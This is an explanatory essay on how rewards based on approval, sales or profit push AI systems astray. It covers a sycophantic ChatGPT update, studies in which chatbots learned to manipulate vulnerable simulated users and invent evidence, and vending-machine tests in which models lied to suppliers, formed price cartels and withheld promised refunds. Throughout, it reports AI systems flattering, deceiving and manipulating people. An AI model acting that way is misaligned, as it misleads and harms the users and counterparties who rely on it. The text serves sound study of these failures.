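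The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

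An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. A student asks the tutoring chatbot whether her essay is ready to hand in. A candid reply lists her mistakes, and a flattering one calls the essay wonderful. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 5, while the approval signal gives them 5 and 9. The reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

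| Weight on the primary signal | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.10 | 6.20 |
| 65% | 6.95 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 6.80 | 6.60 |
| 55% | 6.65 | 6.80 |

Suppose the primary signal starts with 70% of the weight, and the company plans three changes that each take five percentage points from it. If the company tests them one at a time, the weight never falls below 65%, and training still favours candour. With all three, the weight is 55% and training favours flattery. OpenAI's post gives no weights and reports no experiment that retrained the model without the clicks, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

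OpenAI then ran the new version on fixed sets of questions. The results of these offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions.

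The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the same events for the New York Times from interviews with OpenAI's staff. They found that engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on some important points.

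| | The company's account | The newspaper's account |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Users seemed to like the new version | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily (four employees) |
| Testers | Some felt that something was off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH, and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy (three employees) |
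| Cause | Several changes together weakened the primary signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Replacement | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from March that was also sycophantic |

The claim about daily return visits comes only from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI says its A/B tests include "usage patterns", but doesn't say what these showed for this update. The two accounts of the testers' objections seem to conflict, but both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and did not record it as a finding of the formal tests. If so, OpenAI knew more before the launch than its post suggests.

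### The reward failed, and so did the launch decision

The first failure was in the reward, which gave higher scores to sycophantic replies even though OpenAI's own rules discourage sycophancy. Training therefore made the model more sycophantic. The teaching company had a similar gap between its aim and its reward.

Replacing the reward alone would not have prevented the failure in the launch decision. Like the tutoring company that releases whichever version has the best retention, OpenAI could have ended up with a flattering model even without approval clicks in training. Its testers provided separate evidence, but OpenAI gave their opinion too little weight.

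The good A/B results should have reassured the company less than they did. Suppose that one new version in ten is too sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic versions and 60% of the sound ones. Testers say that 60% of the sycophantic versions and 10% of the sound ones feel off. A good A/B result then raises the chance that a version is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. If testers also say that it feels off, the chance is 50%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two tests as independent, but a good A/B result is evidence of sycophancy whenever users are more likely to approve of a sycophantic version than a sound one.

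In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but daily return visits are already a longer-term measure than clicks, and according to the Times' sources, HH did better on that measure too. Neither account gives the length of the tests, so they may have been too short to show whether people would tire of HH after a few months.

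The update did well with test users but drew many complaints within a weekend, possibly because the two groups were judging different things. A test user who receives a compliment on a business idea rates that one reply. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who were comparing examples in public, such as a reply telling someone that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Flattery is much easier to recognise when it is addressed to someone else. These users weren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show that most people disliked HH.

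OpenAI's withdrawal of HH suggests that the company didn't want a model like this. Its choice of GG as the replacement is harder to interpret. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company knew about the sycophancy and accepted some of it to keep those gains.

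That choice may have harmed users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway, and some began before HH, but they make it hard to treat sycophancy as merely irritating.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. The study used simulated users, because deploying manipulative chatbots to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. Their feedback changed the model itself, whereas Chai's experiments used engagement to choose among replies the model had already written.

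The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model, who scored each conversation. The researchers labelled the best conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process with the new chatbot. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single replies marked good or bad, the form real thumbs data takes.

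| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead, which the simulation treated as a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
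| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. The researchers repeated that setting, this time making only 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions contained a different clue instead of implying gullibility.

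Training moves in this direction because doing so raises approval. Suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sensible advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of gets 100%, with the extra two percentage points coming entirely from the people it harms.

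The company could easily miss this. If its staff read 50 randomly chosen conversations, they would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2%. Average scores would hardly change either. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their models and often found little difference from the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

They also tried two kinds of fix. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up to 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have believed the fix had worked.

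The other fix used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. A customer given a false confirmation would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but one talked out of booking might never connect the doubts about the weather to a broken tool.

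When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They are cautious about this result because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply. But the result suggests that a company can't count on finding an openly manipulative plan in that reasoning.

These experiments show that if some users approve of harmful replies, and the chatbot has clues to who they are, training on approval can produce a chatbot that targets them. The experiments don't show how many real users would approve of such replies, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The researchers also describe their advice setting as unrealistic, and their models are small by current standards.

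Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for a different but related group. The company found that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Someone attached to ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily approve of bad advice. But an A/B test on 10,000 users would include only about 15 people with signs of attachment, so whatever happened to them would barely change the test's averages.

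### What real people reward

The best evidence on how real people respond to agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They began by measuring how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their measure was

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + replies that explicitly did not endorse).

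It leaves out replies that took no clear position. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

For one set of questions, Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. The human rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, but 51% is still high. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature.

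HH was not responsible for these results. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from before the April update. The researchers ran all the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Compared with people who got the disagreeing version, those who got the agreeing one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies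 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

The other two experiments used imagined quarrels, and the effects on people's judgement were larger. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who received a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received an agreeing one.

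For a company that trains on approval, the important result is that agreement raised the ratings. A simple way to write this is

rating = benefit to the user + pleasure of agreement + random error.

Collecting more ratings reduces the random error but not the effect of the pleasure of agreement. Suppose a candid reply has a benefit of 6 and gives no pleasure of agreement, while a flattering one has a benefit of 4 and a pleasure of 3. With ten ratings each, the candid reply might come out ahead by luck. With ten million, the averages will be very close to 6 and 7, and the company will be almost certain that the flattering reply is better, even though it benefits the user less. Ratings can still be useful for comparing two replies that agree with the user equally, or for detecting that something has plainly gone wrong, which is what OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means.

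People could correct for this if they noticed the flattery, but they often don't. Participants in the experiments described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted some kinds of manipulation, such as invasions of privacy, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot politeness. A smaller group recognised some of the manipulative replies but accepted or preferred them anyway because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining.

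The *Science* experiments may overstate the size of the bias because they had no neutral chatbot. Each participant got either one that approved of their actions or one that treated those actions as unjustified and immoral. Some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of a harsh critic, and a tactful, candid chatbot might have lost much less approval. The researchers also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case the agreeing chatbot had given them good advice.

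### Heavy use and loneliness

Ratings and return visits don't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this in a trial of 981 adults, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants agreed to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

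After accounting for each person's score at the start, the researchers found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of problematic use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this surprised the team, which had begun the study because of concerns about the voice feature.

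These results don't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Their average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. Loneliness may have led people to use it more, or something else may have increased both.

Adjusting for starting scores doesn't solve this problem, as another invented example shows. A thousand people start the month with a loneliness score of 2 and chat for five minutes a day. In the second week, a hundred of them go through a break-up, which adds 1 to their loneliness and ten minutes to their daily use. The chatbot then takes 0.3 off their loneliness. At the end of the month, the people who chat for 15 minutes a day have a score of 2.7 and everyone else has a score of 2. Everyone started with the same score, so adjusting for it changes nothing. A researcher who saw only minutes and loneliness would find that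 heavy users became lonelier, and might recommend taking the chatbot away from them even though it was helping.

It's also quite possible that long conversations with a chatbot replace evenings with friends. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and Fang and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

People randomly assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. Among people with similar amounts of use, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although the advantage faded with heavier use. This is evidence against a simple rule that more engaging chatbots are worse for people. But the voice affected how long people used the chatbot, so comparing people with equal minutes partly undoes the random assignment.

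Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes might be due to holidays or the season. A better trial would include a group without a chatbot and pay randomly chosen users to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many of GPT-4o's users would say they approved of it because it was good for them, though approval has so far looked like a biased measure that a company should distrust. These users protested when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, and within days the company restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred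 the model's warmth and conversational style.

Users protested again in February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and that some users tried to recreate the model on their own computers. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that people who are excluded by others or neurodivergent might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also said some users could grieve for the chatbot as they would for a friend.

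This preference deserves more weight than a thumbs-up on a single reply, because these users had talked to GPT-4o for months and many were paying for it. They also weren't defending HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates how many people valued it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would raise the estimate to several hundred thousand. Since August, only paying users could choose the model, so its share among people with a choice must have been higher. Most people also use whatever model an app gives them.

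On the other hand, protests don't show whether users benefited from GPT-4o or had become dependent on it. Someone it had helped through a bad year would fight to keep it, and so would someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it. As with social media, people can want something badly and still wish they used it less.

Much depends on whether a company can keep the warmth without the sycophancy. One of the *Science* experiments compared replies in a friendly, human-like tone with replies in a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, but whether the reply agreed with them had a large effect on both. A reply can therefore be warm and still be candid about someone's bad behaviour. But Shi and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others which found that *training* models to be warmer made them more sycophantic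 and less reliable, especially when users seemed vulnerable. A company that trains for warmth may therefore lose some candour unless it rewards candour too.

OpenAI has tried to offer the warmth separately, by letting users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. It says that complaints about losing GPT-4o shaped both models. Some of GPT-4o's supporters were not satisfied, partly because the newer models had more safeguards against the sort of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o.

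### Evidence that would settle it

The two readings of approval lead to different predictions about things that a company could measure.

| Measurement | If approval mostly records a benefit | If approval mostly records the pleasure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate the same advice again a month later | Ratings stay high | Ratings fall as people see how things turned out |
| Some users randomly get a warm, candid chatbot and others a warm, agreeing one | Both get similar approval | The candid one gets much less |
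| Friends or partners report whether a quarrel ended well | Results are at least as good with the chatbot that users prefer | Results are worse with it |
| Researchers follow people for months after they lose a chatbot they liked | Many are still worse off | Most recover, and some are relieved |

The comparison of warm chatbots would also fix the main weakness of the *Science* experiments, because the candid chatbot wouldn't be hostile. Reports from friends and partners would be especially useful because the chatbot hasn't flattered them. OpenAI has also used expert opinion, but its panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed in up to 29% of cases about whether a reply to someone in mental distress was desirable.

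The answer may well differ between users. GPT-4o could have helped most of the people who loved it and badly harmed a few, and an average over all users would then look reassuring. A company would have to recruit enough vulnerable or strongly attached users to study them separately, because a random sample contains very few.

The retirement of GPT-4o was a good opportunity to follow people who lost a chatbot they liked. OpenAI could have removed it for a random half of its remaining users a few months before the rest, and asked both groups how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a single date, 13 February 2026, for its removal from ChatGPT. Outside developers kept access to the model, so researchers could still build a chatbot on it and run a smaller version of the experiment while that access lasts.

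## Systems rewarded for sales or told to make a profit

A system rewarded for sales can gain by making false claims, because customers usually pay before they can tell whether the claims are true. A purchase may therefore be no better evidence than a thumbs-up that the system served the customer well, even though the customer gives up money to make it.

People often cite three set-ups as evidence about training AI on profit. Suppose the tutoring company wants help selling its courses. It could train a sales assistant on which pitches customers choose, tell a finished chatbot to maximise profit without further training, or let a pricing program try different prices and learn from the resulting profits. The sales assistant and the pricing program test what happens when the reward is money or something close to it. The chatbot tests how an existing model interprets a request. Its habits come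 from whatever its developer rewarded earlier, so if it lies to customers, training on profit may not be the cause.

### Training on which pitch wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks where success depends on winning over an audience. In the sales task, the model used an electronics product's Amazon description to write a pitch for it. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and in the social-media task, it wrote a post about a news article. In every task, the model had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

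The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then chose between them while playing 20 different characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used two training methods. With *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the version most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. With *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both versions.

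El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. They used GPT-4o to check the results for various kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the figures for text feedback.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (other tasks) | Other flagged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
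| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | Populist language: 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populist language: 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social-media posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

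The best-known figures from this work are a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and both are easy to misread. The first means that after rejection fine-tuning, Llama beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points in a vote among simulated characters. The second comes from training with text feedback and is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The number of Qwen's social-media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

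### Simulated customers and automated judges

The disinformation check tested only whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. It could catch a post that changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80, but it would miss a false accusation with no number in it.

El and Zou compared each of their checks with human labels on 20 outputs and found good agreement for most of them. That sample is too small for behaviour as rare as misrepresentation. The sales check raised no false alarms on ten honest pitches, but ten pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which could account for all the misrepresentation that the check found in Qwen's pitches before training.

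The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles listing only age, sex, education, income and whether someone lived in a city, the trained models still won more votes. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

In one test, real people made 925 choices between product descriptions written by the trained and untrained Llama models. They preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the trained model's appeal seems to carry over to humans. But the participants didn't buy anything, and the test didn't examine whether they preferred the misleading descriptions in particular.

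Deception probably accounted for little of Llama's success. GPT-4o flagged only 2.60% of its pitches. Even if every flagged pitch won its comparison, and an honest pitch would have won half the time, the flagged pitches would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, while the trained model gained 5.9. If GPT-4o found most of the misleading pitches, a company could throw them away and keep most of the benefit of training. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social-media posts.

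Whether the training failed depends on what the company wants. In one example, a pitch for a sports watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the model trained with text feedback advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description never mentions. A retailer that wants satisfied customers would reject this claim, because some buyers will return the case and American law prohibits deceptive selling. The proxy failed for this retailer because it measured customers' choices before they received the product. A seller that wants sales by any means and expects few complaints would be pleased with the same pitch.

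### Training a prosecutor to persuade

A newer experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. One model played a prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were fairly easy to identify. Another model played a juror, and after each of three rounds it stated the probability that it would convict.

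The prosecutor's reward was

R = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and the format score encouraged properly laid-out answers. With a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The highest possible shift was 0.9. Meanwhile, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

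The habit also spread to situations outside the training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the trained models again invented substantially more claims. This matters for a company that trains a sales assistant on one product and then lets it sell others.

After adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions, Wei and colleagues found that inventing evidence, distorting it and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief. Logical argument also did well. The reward gave the prosecutor no incentive to use logic rather than invent evidence.

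The models may have invented some claims by mistake. When Wei and colleagues asked whether claims the models had invented were true, models that had trained for longer accepted more of them. The models made even more errors when asked mid-trial, while they were still playing the prosecutor. Teaching them to recognise invented claims made them almost perfectly accurate, but they still used about as many bad tactics as before.

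In the most successful remedy, the researchers gave the prosecutor definitions of 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable tactics, trained it on clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, and then subtracted 0.3 from its reward for each unacceptable tactic it used. The table shows the changes they report after 200 steps of training with this penalty.

| Preparation before the penalty | Unacceptable tactics, 4B model | Unacceptable tactics, 8B model | Shift in belief, 4B model | Shift in belief, 8B model |
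|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Definitions and clean examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The prosecutor still became more persuasive, but by much less than the roughly 76% and 132% that the two models gained when they were rewarded only for the juror's belief. Definitions and clean examples also helped without the penalty, but their effect faded as the models continued training for belief alone. A company that wants an honest sales assistant would therefore have to keep honesty in the reward and accept fewer sales.

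The penalty worked better against coercive tactics than against false or distorted claims. One reason may be that it counted each tactic only once per trial. A prosecutor that invented one fact lost 0.3, and lost nothing more for inventing a second or a sixth. The measured improvement may also be larger than the real one, because the same model played the juror, decided which tactics to penalize, and audited the results. The prosecutor could have learned to phrase its claims in ways that this model didn't flag.

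Real people may reward manipulation less reliably than the simulated juror did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with them while pursuing a hidden goal. It changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour, but it was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often. If the same is true of shoppers, training a sales assistant on their purchases would push it only weakly towards manipulation. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with real purchases as the reward, although a large online shop could easily run one.

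### Models told to run a vending machine

Andon Labs, which has AI models run real and simulated businesses, tells models that have already been trained to make money. In its main test, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year, it looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In an "arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

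Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* instructs the model to make maximising profits and its bank balance its primary goal, and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". This means the model's conduct won't affect its score, but it doesn't give the model permission to lie. A salesman whose bonus depends only on his sales still isn't allowed to defraud customers. AIport quotes a broader instruction, "Do whatever it takes", which comes much closer to permission. A model that cheats under that instruction may be doing what it thinks its employer asked for.

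The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026). The table also includes some earlier models, and its balances are averages from games without rivals.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied, according to Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
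| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, and proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Went back on a promised refund, and fixed the price of water with rivals |
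| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. One of Opus 5.5's lies easily meets this standard. It was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had failed to get a lower price from its supplier. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which would save $350 on every thousand cans.

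Radio Royal reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an out-of-date Snickers, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and decided not to pay it. At the end of the year, it congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds. In the arena, its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

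Lying can increase profits, but dishonest models didn't consistently earn more than honest ones. The most profitable model never lied, and the least profitable one in the table quoted real prices. Giving up cartels doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, because these balances come from games without rivals to form a cartel with. The difference between the two is also smaller than the margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average, which is about $2,100 either way.

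Refusing refunds is probably more profitable in the simulation than it would be in a real office. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but doesn't mention the machine's reputation. If reputation has no effect, cheating a customer doesn't reduce later sales, and the simulation lacks one of the conditions that tie profit to users' interests.

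The largest differences may come from how developers trained the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, joined fewer cartels and showed no deception that the testers could find. The model also did worse at the task. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next Claude model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. The testers' explanation is that models misbehave if their training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it to themselves. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because Andon Labs doesn't control the models' training.

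An ordinary vending company would disown most of this conduct. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers its real machines, counts deception and scamming customers as misbehaviour. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are a crime in the United States, so a company that wants lawful profits would also have to reject the cartels, however much they earned. A company that wanted profit by any means would object only if it expected to be caught. Whether the model should have refused refunds is debatable, since businesses properly refuse some claims, but it should have paid any refund it had already promised.

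A simulation is also weaker evidence than a real business, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) points out. A model that suspects its suppliers are imaginary might treat lying to them as part of a game, like bluffing at poker.

### Real shops that gave too much away

Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with Andon Labs on a real version called Project Vend. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. It did badly, mostly because it was too generous. It gave discount codes to employees who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would bear the request in mind. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

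Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had largely stopped the losses. The models still came close to breaking the law. One was ready to agree on a price for onions months before delivery, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic would have disowned both deals, but the model seems to have proposed them more because it didn't know the law than because it was pursuing profit.

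Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine, with a second AI agent acting as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the machine bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin. According to AIport, the journalists had persuaded it to give its goods away. More recently, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a real shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

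The chatbots running these shops had much the same goal as those running the simulated vending machines, but they let customers exploit them. The instruction to make a profit evidently influenced them less than the habit of saying yes to people, which chatbots probably acquire when developers train them to be helpful. The later simulated results suggest that this is changing as models improve at business. But neither the chatbots that were generous to customers nor the ones that lied show how a chatbot would behave if a company trained it on a shop's profits.

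### Pricing programs that learn from profit

Pricing programs learn from profit, and the reward can match the company's aim almost exactly. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had simple programs set prices for competing companies. The main version had two companies, and each program chose from 15 prices in every period. It could see the last price each company had charged, but it couldn't send its rival messages, and nobody told it to cooperate.

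The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Q(s, p) is the estimate for charging price *p* after the two companies have charged the prices *s*. After each period, the program updates the estimate:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)].

Here α is the speed of learning, δ is again the value today of a dollar next period, and *s′* is the pair of prices just charged. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time passes.

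Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 if the companies compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist could. In the main experiment, each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs reached an average Δ of about 0.85. Δ fell to 0.64 with three companies and 0.56 with four.

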